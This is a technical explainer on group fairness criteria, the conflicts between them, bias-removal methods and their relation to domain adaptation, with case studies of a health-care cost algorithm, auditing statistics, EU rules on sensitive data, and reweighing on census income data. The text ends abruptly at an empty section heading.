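# Fairness Constraints and Bias-Removal Algorithms in Machine Learning, and Their Relation to Domain Adaptation

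## Group fairness criteria and changes of distribution

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning measure how differently a model treats groups of people and develop ways to reduce the difference. Most of the models they study are classifiers, which take recorded facts about a person, such as income and employment history, and predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the person will repay a loan. Developers fit a classifier to past cases whose outcomes they know. If sex, race or age correlated with the outcome in those cases, the classifier will usually reproduce the correlation, even where its users do not want decisions to depend on it.

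Several families of algorithms weaken or remove that connection. Many of them are also used in domain adaptation, the branch of machine learning that prepares a model for data distributed differently from its training data, such as scans from a hospital's new MRI machine. The overlap follows from how the two fields define their problems.

### How a group difference enters a model

Suppose a bank trains a classifier on its past loans. Let X be an applicant's features, A the sensitive attribute (the characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups), Y the true outcome, with Y = 1 for repayment, and Ŷ the prediction. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average error on the past loans. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains that, with unlimited data, this model approves an applicant whenever P(Y = 1 | X = x), the chance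 of repayment given the features, exceeds one half. If most men at some income level repaid and most women did not, a model that distinguishes men from women makes fewer errors. Training will favour that model whatever the reason for the difference, even if women repaid less often because the bank had offered them worse terms.

Deleting A from the data, a remedy that researchers call fairness through unawareness, can fail when another input acts as a proxy for A. The Stanford MSE 125 course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* simulates 5,000 people in two groups of about equal size, 0 and 1. Each person has a repayment ability, drawn from the same distribution in both groups, and a proxy that works like a postcode in a segregated city. The proxy equals 0.8 times ability, plus 0.8 for members of group 1, plus noise. Repayment depends on ability and modestly on group, so 49.9% of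 group 0 and 60.4% of group 1 repay. The groups' average predicted chances of repayment differ by 10.5 percentage points in a model that uses group, ability and proxy, and by 14.7 points in a model that uses only the proxy.

The comparison makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. The proxy-only model omits ability as well as the group column, and omitting ability widens the gap because the model then treats group 1's higher proxy values as higher ability. If the model had kept ability, the gap would have narrowed but not closed. Subtracting 0.8 times ability from the proxy leaves the group plus some noise, which is enough to guess a person's group correctly about 79% of the time.

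Real datasets contain many proxies for a sensitive attribute. In an example from *Classification*, visiting Pinterest had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such signal is nearly useless for predicting gender, but a browsing history contains many, and together they predict it well. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls these signals *redundant encodings*. A model trained without the attribute can reconstruct it from them and compute essentially the same function as before. Deleting the attribute can also do harm when it matters for a good reason, such as when the right medication differs by race because race correlates with an underlying medical cause.

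### The criteria

Since an inspection of the inputs settles so little, the usual criteria look at outputs. Each requires some rate to be equal across groups.

Demographic parity, also called independence, requires every group to receive positive predictions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), for all groups a and b.

In practice, people allow some deviation from exact parity. The four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, for instance, uses a benchmark selection rate of at least 80% of that of the most-selected group. Demographic parity can be checked without knowing who would have repaid, which is convenient but also its weakness. Hardt and colleagues point out that a bank could approve reliable borrowers in one group and unreliable ones in another, at equal rates, and still satisfy the criterion. This can happen without malice if the bank has little data on one group.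 They also object that a perfect forecast violates demographic parity when repayment rates differ between groups.

Their alternative, equalized odds (also called separation), compares only people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

For y = 1, this requires every group to have the same true positive rate, the share of good borrowers whom the bank approves. For y = 0, it requires the same false positive rate, the share of defaulters whom the bank approves. Equal opportunity keeps only the condition for y = 1, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, but the false positive rate may differ between groups. A perfect forecast satisfies both criteria.

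That last property is a merit only if the recorded outcomes are reliable. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the example of police searches. If the training labels record whom the police searched rather than who carried contraband, and the police searched minorities on weaker grounds, then a model that predicts these labels perfectly has equal error rates of zero in every group but fully reproduces the discrimination.

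Sufficiency turns the conditioning around. Many classifiers first compute a score R and then approve everyone above a threshold. Sufficiency requires the same score to imply the same chance of a positive outcome in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b), for every score r.

If that chance also equals r itself, the score is calibrated by group. In the 1960s, the psychometrician T. Anne Cleary checked college admission tests with a version of this idea. Ordinary training tends to produce sufficiency without an explicit constraint, because the best possible score, P(Y = 1 | X = x), is calibrated for any group that the features identify. *Classification* demonstrates this with a standard model for predicting income, trained on census data from California, Texas and Florida, whose scores are close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Imposing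 sufficiency therefore changes current practice little. The result depends on the features revealing the group, so a bank that succeeds in hiding A from its model may lose calibration by group.

For a yes-or-no prediction, sufficiency means that a "yes" is correct equally often in every group, and so is a "no". Predictive parity requires only equal precision, which in lending is the share of approved applicants who repay. A calibrated score does not always give predictive parity at every threshold, contrary to what Stanford MSE 125 states. Chouldechova (2017) explains in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that precision also depends on how the scores above the threshold are distributed. Suppose approved applicants score either 0.9 or 0.6, and both scores are accurate in both groups. If 80% of those approved in one group score 0.9, but only 20% in the other, precision is 84% in the first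 group and 66% in the second.

### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose the bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 applicants in group 1 and 20 in group 2 would repay. The groups' base rates are then 0.5 and 0.2. The classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay, approved | 40 | 16 |
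| Would default, approved | 5 | 8 |
| All approved | 45 | 24 |
| Precision | 89% | 67% |

Equalized odds holds exactly, but the two groups' approval rates differ by 21 percentage points, which violates demographic parity. An approval in group 2 is also three times as likely to be a mistake as one in group 1.

No flaw in the classifier causes this. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. The share of a group that the bank approves is

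TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR).

If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their approval rates differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The gap disappears only when the base rates are equal or when TPR equals FPR, but a classifier with equal TPR and FPR is useless because it approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate. To reach parity by approving 45 people in group 2, the bank would need to approve 21 more people there. Only 4 good borrowers in that group remain unapproved, so the false positive rate would rise from 10% to at least 31%.

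Precision is tied to the base rate in a similar way. Chouldechova rearranges its definition into

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR.

If precision is 89% and the true positive rate is 0.8 in both groups, the formula gives a false positive rate of 10% in group 1 and 2.5% in group 2. When base rates differ and forecasts are imperfect, a bank that keeps true positive rates equal can approve the same share of defaulters in each group or make its approvals equally reliable, but not both.

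Chouldechova derived the formula to explain a public dispute. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used a score called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that the score's errors fell more heavily on Black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both races. Stanford MSE 125 recomputes the figures for 5,278 defendants. Among people with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 42.3% of Black and 22.0% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among people with such a rating, 65.0% of Black and 59.5% of white defendants had a new arrest. Both claims were arithmetically correct. The re-arrest rates were 52% for Black and 39% for white defendants, and with rates this different, near-equal precision makes unequal error rates almost unavoidable.

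Neither figure measures how reliable the label is. Police patrol some neighbourhoods far more than others, so arrest records reflect policing as well as offending. Oneto and Chiappa conclude that both sides had chosen criteria unsuited to such data.

The conflict also arises for scores with no threshold applied. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions on a score: it is calibrated by group, people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who turn out negative. All three hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. To see why, let p be a group's base rate, and let u and v be the average scores among positives and negatives. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal its base rate, so u × p + v × (1 − p) = p, which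 gives p/(1 − p) = v/(1 − u). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so p must be too, unless u = 1 and v = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can nearly meet the conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. These results apply equally to scores given by a panel of human judges.

### Before, during and after training

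Once a developer has settled on a criterion, there are three places to enforce it.

The developer can alter the sample before training by reweighting, relabelling or transforming the data until the features are independent of group membership A. Any model trained on the transformed features then satisfies demographic parity, because its predictions depend only on features that carry no information about A. This suits an organisation that releases data for others to use.

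To enforce the criterion during training, the developer adds a constraint or a penalty for violations to the usual goal of minimizing average error. This can give the best accuracy for a given level of fairness, since the algorithm balances the two directly. But it requires access to the raw data and training code, and many such methods work only for particular types of model.

After training, the developer can leave the model unchanged and adjust how its scores become decisions, usually by setting a separate threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues developed a method for equalized odds that starts with a finished yes-or-no classifier and chooses four probabilities of approval, one for each combination of group and original prediction. A small linear programme finds the probabilities that minimise expected cost while equating the groups' error rates. Suppose a classifier correctly approves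 80% of good borrowers in group 1 but only 60% in group 2, with a false positive rate of 10% in both. One way to equalize the odds is to keep the decisions for group 2 and, in group 1, approve a random 74% of those the classifier approved and 3% of those it rejected. This makes good borrowers in group 1 worse off without helping anyone in group 2, which critics call levelling down. The method can do nothing else when the model predicts one group's outcomes poorly, whereas better data or a better model might improve those predictions.

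Adjusting thresholds works on any model, including one bought from a vendor. But it explicitly treats people differently by group, which draws objections and is illegal in some settings. In a case study of US credit scores, Hardt and colleagues found that a lender earned more with a single threshold for everyone than under equalized odds, and more under equalized odds than under demographic parity. *Classification* does a similar analysis of Federal Reserve data on 174,047 people, assuming that a default costs six times what a good loan earns. Under demographic parity, the false positive rate among Black applicants was more than three times that among Asian applicants. Both analyses only adjusted thresholds on an existing score, so a lender free to retrain the model might lose less.

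### Changes of distribution

A model can also fail because its training data come from a source distribution, p_S(x, y), that differs from the target distribution, p_T(x, y), on which users judge it. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) classifies the simple cases by factoring the joint distribution p(x, y) as either p(y | x) p(x) or p(x | y) p(y) and letting one factor change while the other stays fixed. In subpopulation shift, another type, the distribution within each group stays fixed and only the proportions of the groups change.

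| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the mix of features | the chance of each label given the features | A city bank starts lending in the countryside, where incomes differ but a given income implies the same chance of repayment |
| Label shift (prior shift) | the share of each label | the features found with each label | A new maintenance policy makes machine faults rarer, while faulty machines give the same readings as before |
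| Concept shift | the chance of each label given the features | the mix of features | A hospital widens its definition of "complications", so the same patient now gets a different label |
| Subpopulation shift | the proportions of groups | each group's own distribution | Biographies of attorneys come mostly from men in training and from both sexes in use |

The type of shift determines what a developer can correct. The error on the target equals the error on the source after weighting each source example by p_T(x, y) / p_S(x, y). Under covariate shift, this weight reduces to p_T(x) / p_S(x), which a developer can estimate without target labels. Under label shift, it reduces to p_T(y) / p_S(y). For example, if half the source examples and a fifth of the target examples are positive, each positive source example gets a weight of 0.4 and each negative one a weight of 1.6. Under concept shift,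 the weight depends on p_T(y | x), which a developer cannot estimate from unlabelled data alone.

The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) uses the terms less strictly, counting any change in the distribution of features as covariate shift, whatever else changes with it. It also lists two shifts that involve the sensitive attribute A: demographic shift, a change in the distribution of A, and dependence shift, a change in the link between A and Y.

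Subpopulation shift is the change of distribution most closely tied to fairness. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write the source as a mixture Σ α_g P_g of group distributions P_g, and the target as Σ β_g P_g, with new proportions β_g. Suppose a model errs on 5% of a group that makes up nine tenths of the training data and on 20% of the remaining tenth. Its average error is 6.5%. If the groups are equally common in use, the average error rises to 12.5%, although the model and the distribution within each group are unchanged. The error on any mixture is a weighted average of the group errors, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest error. A developer who does not know the new proportions can therefore prepare for the worst case by minimising the highest group error. Yang and colleagues note that when the groups are demographic, this is exactly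 minimax fairness, a criterion from the fairness literature.

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along*, trace much algorithmic bias to these kinds of shift. A model trained to predict the wrong label suffers from concept shift between the training data and the world, while one trained on the right label with too few examples of some group suffers from covariate shift. In their example, models that predict a person's occupation from a biography could switch from "attorney" to "paralegal" when the name and pronouns changed, partly because the training data contained few female attorneys. Calling under-representation covariate shift assumes that people with the same features have the same label probabilities in every group. If these probabilities differ and the features do not fully reveal the group, changing the mix of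 groups also changes p(y | x).

Three fields deal with changes of distribution. Domain adaptation trains a model on a source distribution to work on a known target distribution, usually with the help of unlabelled target data. Domain generalisation trains a model on several distributions, often called environments, to work on one it has never seen; *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes the goal as the lowest worst-case error across all possible environments. Transfer learning reuses a model trained for one task or dataset as the starting point for another. Kouw and Loog define transfer learning more broadly, as any case where the inputs, labels or distribution may differ, and domain adaptation as the special case where only the distribution differs.

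### Group and domain

Fairness and domain adaptation methods both compare distributions across the values of a discrete variable. This variable is A in fairness, with values such as "men" and "women", and the domain in domain adaptation, with values "source" and "target". *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) describes the shared goal as matching a chosen statistic across the variable's values.

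Group fairness criteria and domain-adaptation criteria are similar enough that the same code can be used for both. Modern models convert an input into an internal vector, the representation, before they predict. A common domain-adaptation method measures the distance between the representations of source and target examples and adjusts the model until the distance is small. The goal is marginal invariance, which means that the representation has the same distribution in both domains. If the same program is run on men and women instead of source and target examples, a model that reaches marginal invariance satisfies demographic parity, because its predictions depend only on the representation. Class-conditional invariance, which requires the representation to have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label, gives equalized odds for the same reason.

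The conflicts between fairness criteria also arise in domain adaptation. If the bank's two groups are treated as two domains, the table of approvals shows a label shift. The classifier approves the same share of good borrowers and the same share of bad borrowers in both domains, but the base rate falls from 50% to 20%, so precision drops from 89% to 67%. Imposing marginal invariance then forces equal approval rates on domains with unequal base rates, which causes more errors.

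Fairness researchers normally have outcomes for every group, so they can condition on Y. In domain adaptation, however, the target labels are usually missing, which makes class-conditional invariance much harder to impose and marginal invariance the default.

The deeper difference is in purpose. Engineers use domain adaptation to make a model accurate on a target distribution, and they will drop an invariance constraint if they find that it lowers that accuracy. People may want a fairness criterion for its own sake. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* examines the moral reasons for objecting to differences between groups, and a lawmaker who requires similar selection rates is not making a prediction about future applicants. Lower accuracy is then a drawback to weigh, but it does not show that the requirement was a mistake.

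The two purposes coincide when the constraint holds in the target domain. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a result of this kind for individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar predictions. Enforcing it keeps the error on the target low, provided the true relation between features and outcome respects the principle. In the bank example, if 50 and 20 are the real numbers of good borrowers, demographic parity would force even a bank that knew who would repay to make at least 30 mistakes among its 200 applicants. If instead 50 people in group 2 would repay but faulty records hide 30 of them, the same constraint moves the group's approval rate towards its true share of good borrowers.

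## Detecting bias: a health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019) that faulty records of this kind, which understate one group's true outcomes, distorted the scores of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The care programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so an algorithm scores every patient. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

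The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores and what it was trained to predict, which outsiders rarely can. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, using data from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

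Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients. Diagnoses depend on seeing a doctor, so counting them could understate illness in a group with poorer access to care. The researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure, and found more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients with the same score. They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

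The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. Cost is a plausible stand-in for need because sicker people generally receive more care. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport and work, and to lower trust in the health system and worse treatment within it. Their data do not separate these causes.

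To test the effect of the label, they trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, again without race, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
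| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors, who made the final enrolment decisions, corrected much less of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores.

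The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some of this improvement was due to the design, since illness was both part of the new label and the measure of bias. The experiment used existing data, so it could not test whether anyone became healthier.

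### Why the usual check finds nothing

Developers normally compare a model's scores with the outcome it was trained to predict, and this algorithm passed. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Write R for the score, C for cost, H for illness and E for an average. The algorithm came close to

E[C | R = r, A = Black] = E[C | R = r, A = White],

which is sufficiency for a numerical outcome. At the same time,

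E[H | R = r, A = Black] > E[H | R = r, A = White].

An auditor who has only C cannot detect the second relation. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise concludes that the model would have passed a conventional validity test. A demographic parity check would have misled the auditor by suggesting that the algorithm favoured Black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so the algorithm selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of White patients.

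The source label is cost, while the target label is need. This mismatch is a form of concept shift, so reweighting the patients cannot correct it without measurements of need for at least some of them. A larger sample of cost data would only make the model better at predicting cost.

### Designing an audit

An audit should therefore start from the outcome that matters to the people affected, which may not be the one in the training data. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, piloted on hospital readmission models, includes a check of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs.

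Even the right outcome may be missing for many people. A bank learns who repays only among those it approved, and future applicants may differ from past ones. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to estimate a model's error despite both problems:

target error = E_S[ p_T(X)/p_S(X) × D/π(X) × L ].

Here L is the model's error on a person, D is 1 if the outcome is known and 0 otherwise, π(X) is the chance that someone with features X has a known outcome, and E_S is an average over the source population. If people like one past borrower are twice as common among future applicants as among past ones, and the bank approved a quarter of such past applicants, that borrower counts 2 × 4 = 8 times. The estimate is valid only if approval depended on recorded features alone, so it fails if loan officers also acted on impressions from an interview. The bank must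 also have approved some applicants of every kind, and the relation between features and repayment must stay the same.

An auditor next chooses which groups to compare. Narrow groups, such as Black women over 65, can expose differences that broad averages hide, but they contain fewer people. The metric should reflect the harm that errors cause. *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) suggests equalized odds for loans because wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals both matter. In a care programme, the main harm is that a sick person gets no place, so an auditor might compare how ill people in each group are at equal scores, or compare true positive rates among people who need care.

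The auditor should measure the gap at the score where decisions change, such as the 97th percentile, and should decide before seeing the results how large a gap would require action. Setting that limit afterward makes it easy to excuse any gap.

### How large a gap a sample can reveal

A measured gap is an estimate. Suppose a model's true positive rate is near 0.8 in two groups, and the test data contain 50 positives from one group and 500 from the other. The standard error of the difference is

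√(0.8 × 0.2/50 + 0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.059.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points. If the measured gap is 10 points, the interval runs from about −2 to 22 points. Because this interval includes zero, the auditor cannot rule out chance as the explanation for the gap.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small group. Even with unlimited data on the larger group, the margin would still be 11 points. A test on this sample would miss a real 10-point gap about 60% of the time. To detect such a gap 80% of the time, the auditor would need about 170 positives in the small group. If only a tenth of that group is positive, this means testing about 1,700 people.

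The approximation behind these figures is poor for small counts. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses it for demographic parity only when at least 30 people in the subgroup, and 30 outside it, received each decision. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method, which simulates many pairs of approval rates that are plausible given the counts and takes the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. The paper also calculates when a group is too small to audit. If a model rejects 90% of the population, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all rejected, before the test can find that the model disadvantages it. Simple arithmetic gives the same number, because 35 people who each faced the population's 90% rejection rate would all be rejected with probability 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%.

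Checking many subgroups, however, produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 20 of them at the 5% level should expect one even if the model treats them all alike.

A non-significant result is also weak evidence of equal treatment. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling a subgroup with such a result unresolved and reporting its raw gap, confidence interval, size and smallest detectable gap. The auditor can then collect more data, pool similar groups or examine how the organisation makes its decisions. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, give a rule for choosing between mitigation, more data, monitoring and no action, based on the size of the gap, its uncertainty, the number of people in the subgroup and the stakes. In their simulations, the rule cut the average loss from wrong decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the gap alone. The size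 of that reduction depends on how heavily the user weights false alarms and missed bias.

### When nobody recorded the group

Many organisations hold no data on race or religion. Waller and colleagues note that some avoid collecting it because of concerns, or misconceptions, about whether they may use it for audits. Auditors in the United States often estimate race from surname and address instead. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial make-up of people with a given surname in census data and updates it with the neighbourhood:

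P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

Suppose 40% of people with some surname are Black and 60% are White. If the person's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans, the estimated odds that the person is Black are (0.4 × 3) to (0.6 × 1), or two to one, which is a 67% chance. The formula assumes that people of the same racial group are equally likely to live in a given neighbourhood, whatever their surname.

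Errors in these guesses distort the measured gap. Suppose a bank approves 70% of White and 50% of Black applicants, and a fifth of the people the method places in each group belong to the other. If the mistakes are unrelated to approval, the measured rates are 66% and 54%, so the measured gap is 12 points instead of the true 20.

But mistakes are often related to approval. The method is most likely to misclassify Black applicants in mostly White neighbourhoods, who may also have higher incomes. If the bank approves 60% of them and 40% of an equal number of Black applicants in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and the method identifies only the second group as Black, the measured gap approaches 30 points. An auditor can estimate such errors by asking a random sample of applicants for their race and comparing the answers with the guesses, separately for approved and rejected applicants.

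### Testing for shortcuts

A gap may arise because the model uses group membership as a shortcut to its prediction. Auditors can often recover the group from a model's representation, but that doesn't show that the model uses it. For text, they can swap names and pronouns, as in the attorney example, and see whether the prediction changes. This test leaves subtler signals in place, and it doesn't work on images such as chest X-rays.

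Shortcut testing, a method from medical imaging, varies the amount of group information instead. The auditor trains many versions of the model, each with a second output that predicts the group from the same representation. Training strengthens the group information in some versions and weakens it in others. The auditor then plots the fairness gap against how well the group can be predicted. If the gap grows with the group information, a shortcut is likely; if the gap stays flat, the cause is probably something else. Dependence on the group may still be legitimate, since age, for example, affects the risk of many diseases.

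Biased labels can lead a model to distinguish between groups. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, studied models that mark which pixels of an image belong to an object. Using 30,000 photographs of faces, they shrank the hand-drawn outlines in a growing share of the women's pictures and left the men's unchanged. A model can reproduce this pattern only if it can distinguish women from men. As the share increased from none to all, a measure of the distance between the model's representations of women and men rose from 0.10 to 0.29.

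### Auditing the labels

The same experiment also shows how biased labels can hide a growing gap between men and women. Parikh and colleagues scored the model by dividing the overlap between its outline and the reference outline by their combined area. When the share of women's pictures that were altered rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against the altered labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the gap measured against the original labels rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points. They call this the *biased ruler effect*. A developer trying to reduce the gap measured against biased labels could increase the real gap.

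Their audit looks for suspect labels without needing correct ones. It splits the data into five parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no model is tested on labels it was trained on. It then flags pixels where the model confidently predicts a different label. A prediction counts as confident if its probability is at least the average probability the model gives that label on pixels that already carry it. Finally, the audit compares the rate of flagged pixels across groups and checks whether the labels tend to include too much or too little.

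When the researchers shrank half of the women's outlines, the estimated error rate for women rose from 3.1% to 15.0%, while the men's rate stayed near 3%. The audit also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small. When the researchers altered the outlines on every woman's picture, however, the signal weakened, because the models had learned the altered style and their predictions matched it. On skin images, the estimated error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers added any bias. Differences in annotation could explain this, but so could images that are harder to outline.

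An audit of this kind would probably have missed the problem with the health-care algorithm. The records measured cost accurately, so the predictions of a model trained on them would have been unlikely to contradict them. Finding the bias required a second measure of the outcome. A fairness constraint can sometimes correct biased labels, but a developer needs some idea of how the labels are biased before relying on the constraint.

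### Sensitive data under EU law

Many of these audits need data on ethnic origin, religion or health. EU data protection law classes these as special categories and prohibits their use unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so the rules for using them are less strict.

The EU's AI Act originally contained an exception for bias detection in Article 10(5), which van Bekkum (2025) analysed in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. It covered only providers, the organisations that develop AI systems, and only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, deleted that paragraph and inserted a broader Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may now process special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if they meet six conditions as well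 as the ordinary data protection rules:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, including through pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
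- The provider's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Article 4a extends the permission, on the same conditions, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of all other AI systems and models. The permission covers them only if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The extension does not require them to look for bias, but providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to do so.

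Some of the conditions could make audits harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop a company from sharing the data with an outside auditor, and the deletion rule may force it to collect the data again for a later check. Guessing ethnic origin from surnames probably does not avoid the rules, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal sensitive information are also protected.

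In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to limit the exception to what is strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported, and the final text does so. The digital-rights group EDRi still objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards for such data. The exception keeps the conditions of the old Article 10(5), but many more organisations can now rely on it. A separate reform of EU data rules, which is not yet law, would open more personal data to AI training. Member states agreed their position on it on 21 October 2026, Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

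## Reweighting the training sample: census income data

When an audit finds a gap between groups, a developer can edit the training sample and leave the learning algorithm alone. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe doing this by changing some labels, weighting the examples or resampling them. All three methods make group and label independent in the training data, in the hope that a classifier trained on it will give both groups positive predictions at about the same rate. Kamiran and Calders add that the classifier may use the sensitive attribute in training but should not need it for new people, and that the overall share of positives should stay the same because a bank, for example, can make only so many loans.

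### Three ways to edit a sample

Suppose a sample contains 60 men, 36 of them with positive labels, and 40 women, 12 of them with positive labels. The positive rate is 60% for men, 30% for women and 48% overall.

Massaging changes labels. The developer relabels M women from negative to positive and M men from positive to negative. Each such pair narrows the gap by 1/40 + 1/60, so closing it takes

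M = 0.30 / (1/40 + 1/60) = 7.2 pairs,

which rounds up to 8. To choose the people, the developer trains a model on the original data and ranks everyone by their predicted chance of a positive label. The 8 highest-ranked negative women and the 8 lowest-ranked positive men then swap labels. These are the borderline cases, so changing them should disturb the classifier least. If the labels are wrong because of discrimination, massaging also assumes that the discrimination fell mainly on borderline people.

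Reweighing keeps every label and changes how much each example counts. If group and label were independent, people in group a with label y would make up a share P(a)P(y) of the sample. Their actual share is P(a, y). The weight is the ratio of the two:

w(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y).

For positive women, this gives 0.40 × 0.48 / 0.12 = 1.6.

| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
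| Positive men | 36 | 0.8 | 28.8 |
| Negative men | 24 | 1.3 | 31.2 |
| Positive women | 12 | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Negative women | 28 | 0.74 | 20.8 |

The weighted positive rate is now 28.8/60 for men and 19.2/40 for women, both 48%. Training minimises the weighted error, so misclassifying a positive woman adds twice as much to that error as misclassifying a positive man.

For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders resample each of the four cells until it reaches its weighted size, here about 29, 31, 19 and 21 people. Uniform sampling picks people within a cell at random. Preferential sampling ranks them, as massaging does, and duplicates or drops those closest to the borderline.

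### Results on the Adult data

Kamiran and Calders tested the methods on Adult, a benchmark from the 1990s with 48,842 US census records. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Incomes above that level were 19.45 percentage points more common among the men. A decision tree trained on the unedited data was 86.05% accurate and predicted a high income 16.48 points more often for men than for women. Deleting the sex column left a gap of 16.65 points. Preferential sampling reduced the gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell to 84.3%. It reduced the gap from 17.93 to 0.11 points for a classifier that predicts from the seven most similar people in the training data. Reweighing and uniform sampling also narrowed the gap, but with a worse trade-off with accuracy than massaging or preferential sampling.

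These accuracies measure agreement with the original labels, which puts any correction at a disadvantage. Kamiran and Calders prove that if a perfect classifier must keep its overall positive rate, closing the gap costs it at least

2 × P(men) × P(women) × gap

in accuracy. On Adult this is 2 × 0.67 × 0.33 × 19.45, or about 8.6 points. The tree gave up far less because it was already unsure about many of the people whose predictions changed. If the labels record discrimination, part of the lost accuracy is agreement with that discrimination, and Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on accuracy is then debatable.

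The figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) lists Adult among several popular benchmarks with contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and coding mistakes. The reweighing method is still available, for instance in the fairness toolkit AIF360.

### The target behind the weights

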